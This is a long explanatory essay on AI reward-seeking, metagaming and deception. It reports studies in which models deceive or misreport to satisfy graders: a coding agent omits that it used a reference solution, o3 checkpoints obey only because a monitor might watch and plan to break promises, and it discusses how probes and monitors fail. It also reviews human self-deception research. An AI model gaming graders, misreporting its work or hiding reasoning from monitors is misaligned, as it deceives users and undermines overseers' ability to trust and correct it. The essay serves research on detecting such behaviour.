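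The order of events can help distinguish a plan to deceive from a later recognition that something is wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculating tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to deception at the reported number but not before it. A separate method, which traces how parts of the network influence an answer, showed that the model had computed 491 while reading the question and relied on this more than on the tool. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

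In a more troubling case, the final Mythos 5, working as a coding agent, found the reference solution in a project's history, which the task did not forbid it to consult. In its written reasoning, the model recognised that the task was graded and used the solution, but it left this out of its final report to the user. Where the model justified its choice as ordinary engineering, the verbalizer's output included "reasoning that must appear as 'good engineering practice' not just 'matching the grader'". If this is accurate, the model represented how its justification would look to somebody else, which comes close to strategic manipulation.

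But that description comes from a point where the model was already defending its choice. As with the rigged calculator, it may reflect something the model recognized only after deciding, or the verbalizer may have added the motive. The researchers could edit the description, as they did with "reward" and "penalty", to refer to a grader who welcomed the use of reference solutions. If the model then disclosed the source in its final report, the original omission would have depended on what it expected its grader to think.

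## Grader reasoning during the training of OpenAI's o3

Anthropic found that Claude's awareness of graders grew during training on some coding tasks. Researchers have followed a similar change more closely in o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, because they could test several checkpoints (saved versions) from a single training run. The checkpoints came from a part of the run that used reinforcement learning to improve o3's abilities, before any safety training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (OpenAI, 2026) examined what the checkpoints wrote in their chains of thought. Højmark and colleagues then tested whether beliefs about the grader changed the checkpoints' behavior.

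### Reasoning outside the story

Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in a model's prompt, much as players of tabletop games metagame when they use knowledge from outside the game to decide what their characters do. In one of their tests, the prompt described an unsolvable software problem, and a late o3 checkpoint speculated about whether hidden tests would expose its workaround. In another, the instructions prohibited using code for intermediate calculations. The checkpoint first reasoned that nobody could know if it used code, then that a monitor might see the code run, and decided to obey. That reason for obeying would not apply if it believed nobody was watching.

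Metagaming is broader than suspecting a test. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in ordinary use, and o3 often used the words for these interchangeably. It can also metagame while being wrong about what the grader rewards. In the terms Anthropic used for Claude, written metagaming includes both nominal and exploitative grader awareness. It excludes cases where the prompt gives all the available information about grading, since that information is part of the scenario the prompt sets up.

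### What grew during the run

On alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as falsifying records, the share of samples in which o3 wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during training, although the training included no such scenarios. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, which were hard engineering tasks, so o3 had not started to suspect an alignment test regardless of the task. Metagaming in the broader sense became more common on both kinds of test.

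Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked whether later checkpoints mention graders more often just because they write more. They used Log Falsification, a test in which the model has recorded values above a permitted limit and faces penalties unless it falsifies them. The share of samples with metagaming rose steadily across checkpoints, while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant.

The reasoning also depended on the incentives in the prompt. In one version of a question-and-answer test, the prompt stated that the model was being evaluated and that a score *above* a certain threshold would block its deployment. In a second version, a score *below* the threshold would block it. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the first version, where a model might have a reason to do badly on purpose. The reasoning is therefore unlikely to be just a verbal tic. But a model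 could also think harder about a test that punishes good answers simply because such a test is strange.

A search for obvious keywords would have missed much of the change. Early on, o3 rarely used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", but it increasingly used them to refer to oversight outside the scenario. The researchers spotted these words only by reading many transcripts. The model also came to use "Redwood", from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, as a loose label for almost anything to do with tests, alignment or deception. Across five of the alignment tests, it used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

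o3 did not consistently behave worse as it reasoned more about graders. In one test, the model fills in a survey privately and then must give a copy to a safety board that may refuse it upgrades. Its reasoning about oversight increased during training, but its rate of misaligned actions started high and ended at about the same level. The researchers found no sign that o3 had taken on a malicious persona, and it rarely succeeded in cheating on its training tasks.

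### What remained after alignment training

OpenAI later gave o3 alignment training, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late checkpoint with the version the company released. On the impossible software problem, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples. On Log Falsification, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the test that punished high scores, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%.

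The large drop on Log Falsification may mean that the released model behaves honestly for the reasons its developers intended, or that it still considers the grader but no longer writes about it. The researchers could not yet tell which. Alignment training has its own graders, so a model could get through this training by adjusting its guesses about what those graders reward.

Metagaming is rare in ordinary use, at least in written form. The researchers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The two samples came from different models, so the figures are not comparable.

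### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues changed what four checkpoints from the same run believed about their grader. Their method, contrastive synthetic document finetuning, works as follows.

1. The researchers choose a matter of style with no right answer. A Python programmer can build a list in a single expression, called a comprehension, or step by step in a loop.
2. A language model writes about 4,600 documents, such as blog posts, memos and academic papers, about a world in which OpenAI's automated code grader rewards comprehensions. It writes the same number about another authority that prefers loops.
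3. The researchers train one copy of the checkpoint on all these documents, and a second copy on a set with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies do the same coding tasks, and the researchers count how often each one uses comprehensions.

The other authority is the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, or an invented European law. The law serves as a control because it should matter little to a coding model. The documents describe only what each party wants and never show a model acting on those wishes, because the copies could then imitate that model.

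An earlier version of the method used documents about only one authority and did not work. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a European law that required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it used comprehensions. Giving the two authorities opposite wishes blocks this inference.

If p₁ is how often a behaviour occurs in the copy that has learned that the grader wants it, and p₂ is how often it occurs in the copy that has learned the reverse, the log-odds gap is

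gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

A gap of zero means swapping the beliefs made no difference, and a positive gap means the model sided with the grader. The researchers use log-odds because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. A rise from 50% to 60% adds about 0.4 to the gap, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds about 0.7.

Each checkpoint required 36 separately trained copies, one for each combination of three matters of style, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's lead over each of the other three authorities grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps among those three changed much less.

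### Breaking a promise

Using a comprehension harms nobody, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. In this version, the model can finish a coding task only by using a file-editing tool, but a supervisor will grant the necessary rights only if the model promises never to use that tool. One copy of the model learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

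| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, ln(0.87/0.13) is 1.90 and ln(0.09/0.91) is −2.31, a gap of about 4.2. For the early checkpoint, the two terms are −0.41 and −1.15, a gap of about 0.75. Swapping the beliefs therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. In Log Falsification, the gap was also small early and large late.

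Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore changed little, and most of the gap comes from the copy that learned the grader rewards honesty. It is encouraging in one respect that a belief about grading was enough to make the model keep its word. But the other copy had read just as much about a leadership that demands honesty, and its behaviour hardly changed. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced broken promises well below their original rate. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model think of it, regardless of who the documents said wanted it.

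In one chain of thought from the late checkpoint, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure and considered admitting that it couldn't finish. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests and would fail such an answer, so it planned to make the promise and break it, which it described as "explicit deception". The researchers picked this transcript for its clarity, so it isn't evidence of how common such reasoning is. It does show that a model can seek reward without trying to deceive the grader, since this one planned to deceive its supervisor in order to satisfy the grader.

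### Models with known targets

Nobody knows in advance whose approval o3 seeks, so Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models where they knew the answer. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the target of all three. For instance, when the grader's and users' preferences conflicted, the grader-pleasing version used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often if the grader wanted them than if users did.

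The method worked less well on the user-pleasing version, which leaned slightly towards the grader on the other three sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to its training, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training had not fully taught it to favour users. The user-pleasing version did move towards users compared with the original, which supports this explanation. It also suggests that the change in the gap from one version of a model to another is more reliable than the sign of the gap in either one.

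Two models that Redwood Research had trained without the involvement of Højmark and colleagues provided a more independent check. Both had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average difference in the use of comprehensions, in the direction the grader favoured, was 33 points for gpt-oss-120b before the training and 86 after. For Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points before and 15 after. Redwood had separately got the impression that the training had a stronger effect on gpt-oss-120b than on Kimi K2.5.

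The documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning only to edit tests should not have made the cheating version more sensitive to a grader's preference for lists. Its greater sensitivity suggests that the training had also taught it something more general about satisfying graders.

### How secure the rise is

The evidence that reward-seeking grew comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and the growth was uneven. On the short Python tasks and the promise test, the gap in coding style between the grader and every other authority almost certainly grew. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the estimated probability that the gap between the grader and users had grown was only 17%. The preference for users over European law, which served as a control, probably rose too, though by much less than the preferences for the grader.

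Late checkpoints also recalled the documents more often, which could widen the gap even if they gave no more weight to the grader's preferences. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only samples whose reasoning correctly recalled an authority's preference and misattributed none. The gap in the grader's favour still grew. However, on ten of the 14 sets of tasks, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples, so the comparison is based on very few cases.

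In their chains of thought, the checkpoints mentioned the grader's preferences far more often than anyone else's, which they almost never brought up. In many of the coding-style samples, then, the model's reasoning may have covered only the grader's preferences, without any choice between the grader and the user. This still counts as reward-seeking on the researchers' definition, since the behaviour depends on a belief about the grader, but it is a milder fault than knowingly overriding the user.

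The most awkward result comes from a simpler version of the experiment, in which Højmark and colleagues stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt. Both checkpoints favoured the grader, but the late one did not always favour it more. When the preferences were in the user's message, the grader's lead over users rose from 56 points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one, while its lead over the leadership barely changed, from 50 to 48. When the preferences were in the developer's or system's instructions, the grader's lead was larger at the early checkpoint.

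The researchers' explanation is that a stated conflict looks like a test, and that the late checkpoint reasons more about what the test is for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, describes such measurements as "bound to fail". Some independent evidence supports this. GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons, but a one-line label hinting at a hidden task changed these to −9 and −5. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its response to anything in the prompt.

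Part of the argument is circular, though. The researchers distrust the prompt version partly because it doesn't show the rise they expected, so they can't also count that failure as evidence that the rise is real. The case for a rise depends on the document method, which the team had to adjust extensively before it gave reliable results. They acknowledge that if they found no reward-seeking in a new model, it might only be because the documents had not worked.

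A model could also realize that the documents are fake. Højmark and colleagues had other models scan about 80,000 samples for signs of this and read the most suspicious ones themselves. They found one case, in which a cheating model wondered whether the information about grading was a red herring. The scan could detect only doubts that the models wrote down. In a discussion of the study, one of the researchers said that fake documents might stop working on more capable models, which would more easily notice that the claims don't fit with everything else they know.

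### A matter of degree and context

Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree, with no threshold at which a model becomes a reward-seeker. They also measure it on a particular kind of task, so the same model can have a large gap in coding, for instance, and none in ordinary chat.

According to one of the researchers, late o3 checkpoints speculated about hidden tests even when asked only to fix bugs in a program, but almost never did so on very simple coding exercises or single questions in a chat. A large gap on coding tasks is therefore poor evidence of how the same model would treat the user who misremembers the date of the *Titanic*.

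The method could be extended to such cases. When a reader asked whether it could measure sycophancy, Højmark or a coauthor replied that it should work for other dispositions too. One copy of a model might learn that its raters reward corrections while its developer prefers tact, and the other copy might learn the reverse. If only the first copy corrected the year, the model's tact would depend on what it believed about its raters. If the tact were a habit triggered by "I remember that", both copies should show it equally.

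Even where behaviour depends on beliefs about a grader, the concept has no sharp boundary. Højmark and colleagues note that awareness of one's situation comes in degrees and that models may divide up ideas such as "grader", "reward" and "oversight" differently. Metagaming and reward-seeking can also occur separately, since a model can think at length about its grader and then ignore or defy it. Conversely, Claude followed the reward rule in the odd-number test without comment, whereas a late o3 checkpoint answered 4 in a version of that test and wrote that it was doing so for the grader.

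The definition doesn't depend on why a model wants to satisfy its grader. A model might value approval for its own sake or seek it to avoid being retrained, and it would show a gap in either case. The motive still matters for safety. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list that followed the study, suggests that wanting to avoid retraining gives the strongest reason to expect a reward-seeking model to resist further alignment.

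### How to read the transcripts

Critics have objected both to the concept of metagaming and to what the transcripts are said to show. One argues that a prompt has no fixed scenario for a model to step outside. Two people could write the same prompt, one regarding the grading as separate from the task and the other expecting the model to consider how someone will judge its answer. The model has only the text, so it must infer what the writer intended, and that inference may already count as metagaming under the definition.

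The critic's main example is a transcript in which the late checkpoint had to decide whether a sample question was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". The sample was an ordinary benchmark question, which developers or anyone else might have used, and the model could choose only from fixed answers. It tried at length to work out who had written the question and which dataset it came from. The critic had to look up the original paper to find the official answer, and considered the model's reasoning a sensible response to a badly worded question.

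Log Falsification could puzzle the model in a similar way, because its instructions push the model towards a goal that requires deceit. One of the researchers has said that o3 looked for reasons why anybody would give it such instructions, and sometimes guessed that its answers would help train a deception detector. This looks more like an attempt to make sense of a strange request than a settled wish for reward.

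One of the researchers replied that the critic had picked the most confusing case and treated it as typical. The post included that transcript to show that the reasoning fits neither a simple aligned nor a simple misaligned motive. In clearer cases, such as the worry that a monitor might see forbidden code, the model considers oversight that its task never mentioned. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had also said that metagaming is not harmful in itself. The researcher agreed that the concept needs a better definition, and has elsewhere compared inferring a single reason from one of these chains of thought to reading tea leaves.

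Judging by the transcripts, the critic therefore has a good case about motive, and the researchers largely concede it. The belief experiments are harder to explain as confusion, because the model's behaviour changed systematically with what it had learned about the grader. They still allow a charitable reading, in which a model unsure what counts as success treats the grader's preferences as the best available evidence of what the task requires. That would be a reasonable guess about quotation marks or loops.

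This defence is less convincing for the broken promises, because the documents described the leadership's demand for honesty just as plainly and the model had given its word. But if the late checkpoint seldom recalled the leadership's wishes, as in the coding-style experiments, it may have broken some promises without deliberately going against those wishes. Counting only the samples whose reasoning mentions both the leadership's and the grader's wishes would show how often the model knowingly sided with the grader.

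The critic accepts that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but still disagrees with the researcher about how far this extends beyond tasks that look graded. In the critic's daily use, recent models had irritating fixed habits but did not look for ways to score points. The researcher answered that other people regularly see models cheat in everyday coding. Both accounts could be accurate, since the critic mostly discusses software design with the models, while the other people leave them to work alone on long tasks with tests to pass.

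## Human self-deception and its value for persuading others

In the clearest of the o3 transcripts, the model described its own plan as deception. People often mislead others without planning to. A man who has convinced himself that his old car is reliable will sincerely tell a buyer that it is. If sincerity makes people more persuasive, a model that doesn't represent its answer as false might also fool its evaluators better than one that does.

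### Trivers's hypothesis

In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people fool themselves in order to fool others. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* contrasts this with psychology's usual explanations, that flattering beliefs feel good or motivate people. Good feelings alone don't help anyone survive or reproduce, and evolution could have made people more motivated without distorting their view of reality.

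Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) set out the full theory in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*. They argue that people who believe their own falsehoods avoid the signs of deceptive intent that a conscious liar may give off. Self-deceivers also avoid the mental effort of lying, and if the truth comes out, others may punish a sincere mistake less than a lie. Besides helping with particular deceptions, self-deception lets people show more confidence than they have earned, which brings social rewards.

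Von Hippel and Trivers also explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived. Mental processes can operate separately, so a person can consciously believe the flattering version while keeping an accurate one in unconscious memories or attitudes. Their theory also allows a simpler case, in which the person never takes in the unwelcome information and so has no accurate version. The difference matters for models because a detector might find a truth that the network has stored, but not one it never learned.

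### Stopping when the evidence looks good

In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) asked 306 people online to write a persuasive speech about a fictional man called Mark, with a bonus for effectiveness. They told some writers to make Mark seem likable and some to make him seem unlikable, and let the rest convey whatever impression they formed. The writers learned about Mark from a series of short videos and could stop watching at any break. For some, the early videos showed good behaviour, such as returning a wallet, and later ones showed bad behaviour, such as punching a friend. Others saw the bad behaviour first.

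When writers paid to praise Mark saw his good behaviour first, they stopped watching sooner, formed a better opinion of him, and wrote speeches that other participants found more convincing. Writers paid to criticise him showed the reverse pattern.

The judges rated written text, so a shaky voice or a shifty look can't explain the difference. The experiment is therefore closer to a chatbot's situation than a face-to-face interview would be. It is weaker evidence that *belief* made the speeches better, because someone who has seen mostly good deeds has plenty to praise and no punch to explain away, and might write a more convincing speech whatever they privately think of Mark.

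### Overconfidence before an interview

In a Munich experiment reported in *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) gave 288 people an intelligence test in groups of four. They then told half of the participants, the contestants, that they could earn €15 by convincing an interviewer that they had finished in the top two of their group. Before any interview, everyone privately estimated their own chance of having finished in the top two, and the payment scheme made an honest estimate the best strategy.

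The contestants estimated 62.0% on average and the others 57.8%, although the true average had to be 50%. The difference was barely significant and depended on one very pessimistic person in the comparison group. In a repeat of the experiment with 400 people, the difference was larger, at 60.8% against 54.4%.

The researchers had to vary confidence separately from ability to see whether confidence persuades. A computer drew a ball for each contestant from an urn of 20. The urn held 15 black balls if the contestant was in the top two, but only 5 if not. Two people who had done equally well could therefore get different news by luck, and their confidence shifted accordingly. Each contestant then sat opposite an interviewer and stated in one sentence the probability that they had been in the top two. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the interviewer's estimate by 0.32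 points.

Most of this effect seems to have come from the contestants' manner. In the 2017 working paper on the same experiment, an extra point of private confidence raised the number a contestant stated by only 0.26 points, and each stated point went with a rise of 0.28 in the interviewer's estimate. Stated confidence therefore accounts for roughly 0.07 of the 0.32 points. The researchers describe the verbal and non-verbal channels as about equally important, but they are comparing the effect of a point of stated confidence with that of a point of private confidence. Trivers's theory predicts this advantage in manner, which a chatbot would not have.

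The effect is small. The prospect of an interview raised confidence by 4 to 6 points, which at a rate of 0.32 points per point of confidence would raise an interviewer's estimate by only 1 to 2 points. In the repeat experiment, contestants who knew about the interview when they gave their estimates did no better in it than those who learned of it afterwards, and the gap in confidence had almost disappeared by the end. The researchers therefore showed that a chance to persuade raises confidence and that confidence persuades, but they did not show that people gained from this extra confidence.

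They also looked at why the prospect of an interview inflated people's estimates. The effect was larger among people who thought that confidence helps in interviews, though this difference was only marginally significant. They found no evidence that guilt about lying, wishful thinking or a desire to look consistent explained the effect.

### Debaters who argue an assigned side

Experienced persuaders might be less prone to such bias, especially if they are paid for accuracy. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) tested this in *Self-Persuasion* by surveying 473 debaters at four international competitions, where organisers randomly assign each team to argue for or against a motion. Debaters have 15 minutes to prepare and can't look anything up. Just before speaking, they privately estimated the chance that certain factual statements were true, and the chance that the teams in favour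 would win most of the other debates on the same motion. They could earn money for accurate answers.

After those 15 minutes, debaters on opposite sides already disagreed about the facts by 7.2 percentage points, with each side more inclined to believe the statements that helped it. They disagreed by 5.9 points about which side would win in the other rooms. Both gaps remained similar in size after an hour of hearing the opposing arguments, and raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias about facts as the others, but just as much about which side would win.

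The average effect was about a fifth of that in earlier laboratory studies. One of those studies, Soldà and colleagues' *Strategically delusional* (2020), is especially relevant here because its participants persuaded others in writing. They too became overconfident when they expected to persuade, looked for flattering feedback, and were more persuasive as a result. But their confidence rose by only 0.11 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 in the interview experiments.

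Adjudicators gave slightly higher scores to debaters who already leaned toward their side before learning which side they would argue. This result is only marginally significant, but it has the advantage that the match between belief and side arose by chance rather than through the debater's talent for self-persuasion.

It is also unclear whether the bias exists *because* it persuades. Debaters thought of nearly one more argument for their own side than for the other. The researchers estimate that this imbalance explained 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence. People may look for the arguments they will need and then fail to allow for how one-sided their search was. Schwardmann and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate this explanation from Trivers's.

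### How much there is to hide

Hiding the signs of lying helps little if nobody can detect them. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, and found that people without special training correctly classify 54% of statements as lies or truths. They judge 47% of lies to be deceptive, but also 39% of truths. If others suspected a perfect self-deceiver only as often as an honest speaker, self-deception would reduce the risk of suspicion by just 8 percentage points. In the experiments in *Why Don't People Lie More*, viewers believed true videos 56% of the time and false ones 52%, which would make the reduction only 4 points.

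Schwardmann and van der Weele reply that laboratory experiments understate people's ability to detect lies. A spouse has years of experience with the speaker, and a recruiter or loan officer may have had training. To test this, they gave some interviewers a three-minute lesson on the signs of lying. But very few contestants in those sessions received misleading feedback, so they could not separate the effect of confidence from that of ability.

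Confidence may also help for reasons that have little to do with hiding a lie. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) reports that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59). A speaker who seems sure and capable should therefore arouse less suspicion, whether or not the statement is true. Any lighter punishment would matter only once the facts are out, so that possible benefit doesn't depend on anyone's skill at reading faces either. None of these experiments tested that part of the theory.

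### Motivated belief without an inner deceiver

Self-deception, taken literally, seems impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* describes two paradoxes. A person must believe that something is false in order to deceive, yet believe that it is true in order to be deceived. The person must also deceive themselves intentionally, but deception would seem to fail once its target knew of the intention.

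The philosopher Alfred Mele avoids both paradoxes by dropping the comparison between self-deception and lying to someone else. In his account, people deceive themselves when a motive biases how they treat the evidence and this leads them to a false belief, even though the evidence they have favours the opposite. They need never have believed the truth or intended to mislead anyone. The writers who stopped watching once they liked Mark fit this description, since each only had to feel that they had seen enough.

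The psychologist Hugo Mercier raised a similar objection when he told Scientific American that the concept of self-deception is misleading because no part of a person deliberately fools another part. Schwardmann and van der Weele think von Hippel and Trivers have effectively answered such conceptual objections. But they themselves use "self-deception" only as a metaphor for beliefs that people adopt because of what the beliefs will do for them, and they don't claim to have shown that their contestants held two contradictory beliefs.

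Mele's account is compatible with Trivers's hypothesis about why the bias exists. A bias that helps people persuade others could spread through a population even if nothing in anyone's mind aims at persuasion. Approval training could similarly strengthen whatever produces convincing errors in a model. The comparison is imperfect because Mele's self-deceiver wants something to be true, while a model with a cued habit need not want anything.

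### The cost of believing it

False beliefs also harm the people who hold them. Overconfident traders lose money, and overconfident executives buy the wrong companies. Mercier suspects that overconfidence backfires in the long run. The debaters had about a 65% chance of winning the accuracy prize, compared with 69% for adjudicators, who answered the same questions without arguing a side. When the prize was €50, the bias therefore cost a debater a modest €2 or so on average.

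The reply is that such drawbacks can be worth accepting where others can't easily measure ability. Von Hippel and others followed almost 1,000 Australian schoolboys for two years. Overconfidence about sport predicted greater popularity but not better mental health or athletic performance, while overconfidence about intelligence didn't predict popularity at all. The benefits therefore seem to depend on what the audience values. A belief also does less harm if its holder rarely has to act on it, as with a debater who can forget about the motion once the tournament is over.

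### What a lie detector can find in a model

Probes for lying look for a sign that a model represents its own statement as false. There may be no such sign if the model sincerely holds the false belief or has learned only a reflex. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, noticed that this undermines many tests of lie detectors. A model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. The three researchers examined seven families of models trained to deceive and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they claimed.

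They therefore trained 13 models whose chains of thought reveal the hidden belief. One reasons that its user is female and chooses feminine word forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Another gives uncritically positive feedback only to users who appear to be Anthropic researchers.

When a prompt told ordinary models to lie, detectors that didn't use the chain of thought had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. On the specially trained models, they scored only 0.50 to 0.65. These models still represented the truth, so a detector's failure, like that of the probe Wen and colleagues tried, is poor evidence that a model is sincere.

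Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results four months later. They trained larger probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that contradicted something established earlier in the transcript. They then tested a probe on two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, which only one of them had. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and the probe could not have told a lie from an honest denial by the text alone. It flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

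This is strong evidence that a probe can respond to what a model believes about its own statement. It also suggests how self-deception would defeat a probe. If a probe does not flag a denial because the model believes it, the probe should also miss a falsehood that the model believes. The test did not check this prediction, because the honest denials in it were true. Hollinsworth and colleagues aimed to detect only statements that a model believes to be false, not misleading truths or sincere mistakes.

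Role-play offers an indirect test. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that probes for truth, lies and deception often fail when a model plays a character with false beliefs. The network may process the character's statements as sincere, so that no conflict arises. But the same probes responded to irrelevant features that tend to accompany lies, which could explain the failures instead. Haralambiev's probe missed a model that had learned to justify its hostility, but that result is similarly ambiguous.

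### Whether training changes the belief or only the statement

Trivers's theory depends on private beliefs leaking out. People's faces and voices may reveal what they believe, so evolution could favour changing the belief as well as the words. A chatbot's rater sees only text, so two models that give the same false answer earn the same reward, whatever each represents internally. Ordinary approval training therefore puts no direct pressure on a model to believe what it says.

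Accuracy checks have the opposite effect. Suppose a model trained on both user approval and answer keys came to represent 1913 as the year the *Titanic* sank. It would please a user who remembers 1913 but get the date wrong on every quiz. A model that represents the year as 1912 and lets the mistake pass only with that user would do well on both. The lost quiz points are like the debaters' lost euros, except that they directly shape the model. We should therefore expect training to change what the model says, not what it believes, wherever something else in training rewards the correct fact. Pandey's finding that models still register an error while agreeing with it fits this expectation.

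Something like self-deception is more plausible for beliefs that training does not check against an answer key. Williams and colleagues trained therapy chatbots that learned to encourage vulnerable users and, when asked to reason, usually justified this as good for the user. The chatbots' training did not reward an accurate view of what was good for the user. If the chatbots internally represented their advice as helpful, training would have changed both what they believed and what they said. But they may have produced the justification without believing it.

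Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest telling the cases apart by removing the pressure to say something false and asking again. A model that tells a neutral questioner "1912" still has the correct date, while one that says "1913" to everybody has probably learned the wrong date. The method is harder to apply to advice, where even a neutral question may prompt the same justification.

Developers could also create the missing channel themselves by penalising a model whenever a probe or a reader of its chain of thought detected a lie. The model could then avoid the penalty by becoming honest, but also by hiding the evidence or ceasing to represent the statement as false. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that developers have already accidentally put pressure on models' written reasoning several times.

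The other advantages of self-deception in Trivers's theory apply to language models to different degrees. A model does about the same amount of computation for each word whether the word is true or false, so lying need not slow it down. A complicated lie may, however, require written reasoning that a monitor can read. The advantage of lighter punishment applies more closely, since a developer may fix a mistaken model but withdraw one that lies.

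### Which evaluators it should fool

Unrepresented deception should do best against evaluators who look for insincerity. A monitor that reads the chain of thought would find no plan to mislead, and a probe for known falsehoods would have nothing to detect. In experiments by Cooney and colleagues, the chain-of-thought judge was the most accurate detector, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models that wrote down their hidden beliefs. A model with no hidden belief would not provide that evidence.

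A model that believes its own error should find human readers only slightly easier to fool, because they see no face and people are poor at catching lies even when they do. Sincere belief might still produce a more coherent and one-sided case, as in the speeches about Mark, but a capable model could write the same case without believing it.

In the experiments in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), language-model judges tended to treat factual accuracy as a proxy for honesty, and they excused many deceptive personal stories because the tone seemed sincere. Such a judge will reject a sincere error if it can check the fact. If it can't, a sincere tone may be enough to persuade it, and a model can adopt that tone whether or not it believes its answer.

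Evaluators who check the answer itself don't need to detect insincerity, and a model that misleads them without representing that it is doing so may even be at a disadvantage. A model that knows its answer is false could give the true one whenever it expects a check, but a model that is sincerely wrong or following a habit will keep making the same mistake. If one in ten of that model's answers is wrong, an evaluator who checks 50 at random will almost certainly find an error (1 − 0.9⁵⁰ is about 99.5%), while a strategic model that recognised the checks could pass all 50.

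## Whether tailored answers count as deception

Someone who sincerely repeats a falsehood misleads the listener, but many philosophers would deny that this is deception. If the same is true of language models, much of their tailoring of answers to raters isn't deception either, however much harm it does. Intentional deception means causing a false belief on purpose. Functional deception, which requires no intention, means sending a signal that misleads its receiver and persists because misleading benefits the sender.

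### Causing a false belief on purpose

Dictionaries define deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. In *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), James Mahon objects that this includes accidents. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul assumes she means C. S. Lewis. Steffi has caused Paul to believe something false, but only by accident. The traditional definition therefore adds that the deceiver must cause the false belief intentionally, and must know or believe that it is false. Under this definition, someone can still deceive using only carefully chosen facts.

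Some of the changes philosophers have proposed to this definition matter for chatbots. The user who remembers the *Titanic* sinking in 1913 was wrong before the conversation began, so the model hasn't caused a new false belief. Most revised definitions cover this case by including acts that help someone keep a false belief. In the philosopher Thomas Carson's view, a deceiver also doesn't have to think the belief is false, as long as he doesn't hold it himself. If Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous, Carson would say that Michael has deceived her.

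In 1977, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan defined deception more broadly. They included letting someone keep a false belief, as when a parent doesn't correct a child's belief in Santa Claus, and leaving someone without a true belief. They also held that deception can be unintentional. Mahon replies that keeping people ignorant is different from deceiving them, because not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from wrongly thinking it is Riga.

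### Intention in a causal game

These definitions all rely on intention, which is hard to apply to software. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that engineers could test. An agent intends an outcome if, were that outcome guaranteed anyway, some other action would suit the agent just as well. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he wouldn't light the fire if the money were coming anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

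Formally, let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative, U the agent's payoff and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intends Y if, for some π′,

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y held as π would have left it]

and no smaller set of outcomes or situations would be enough.

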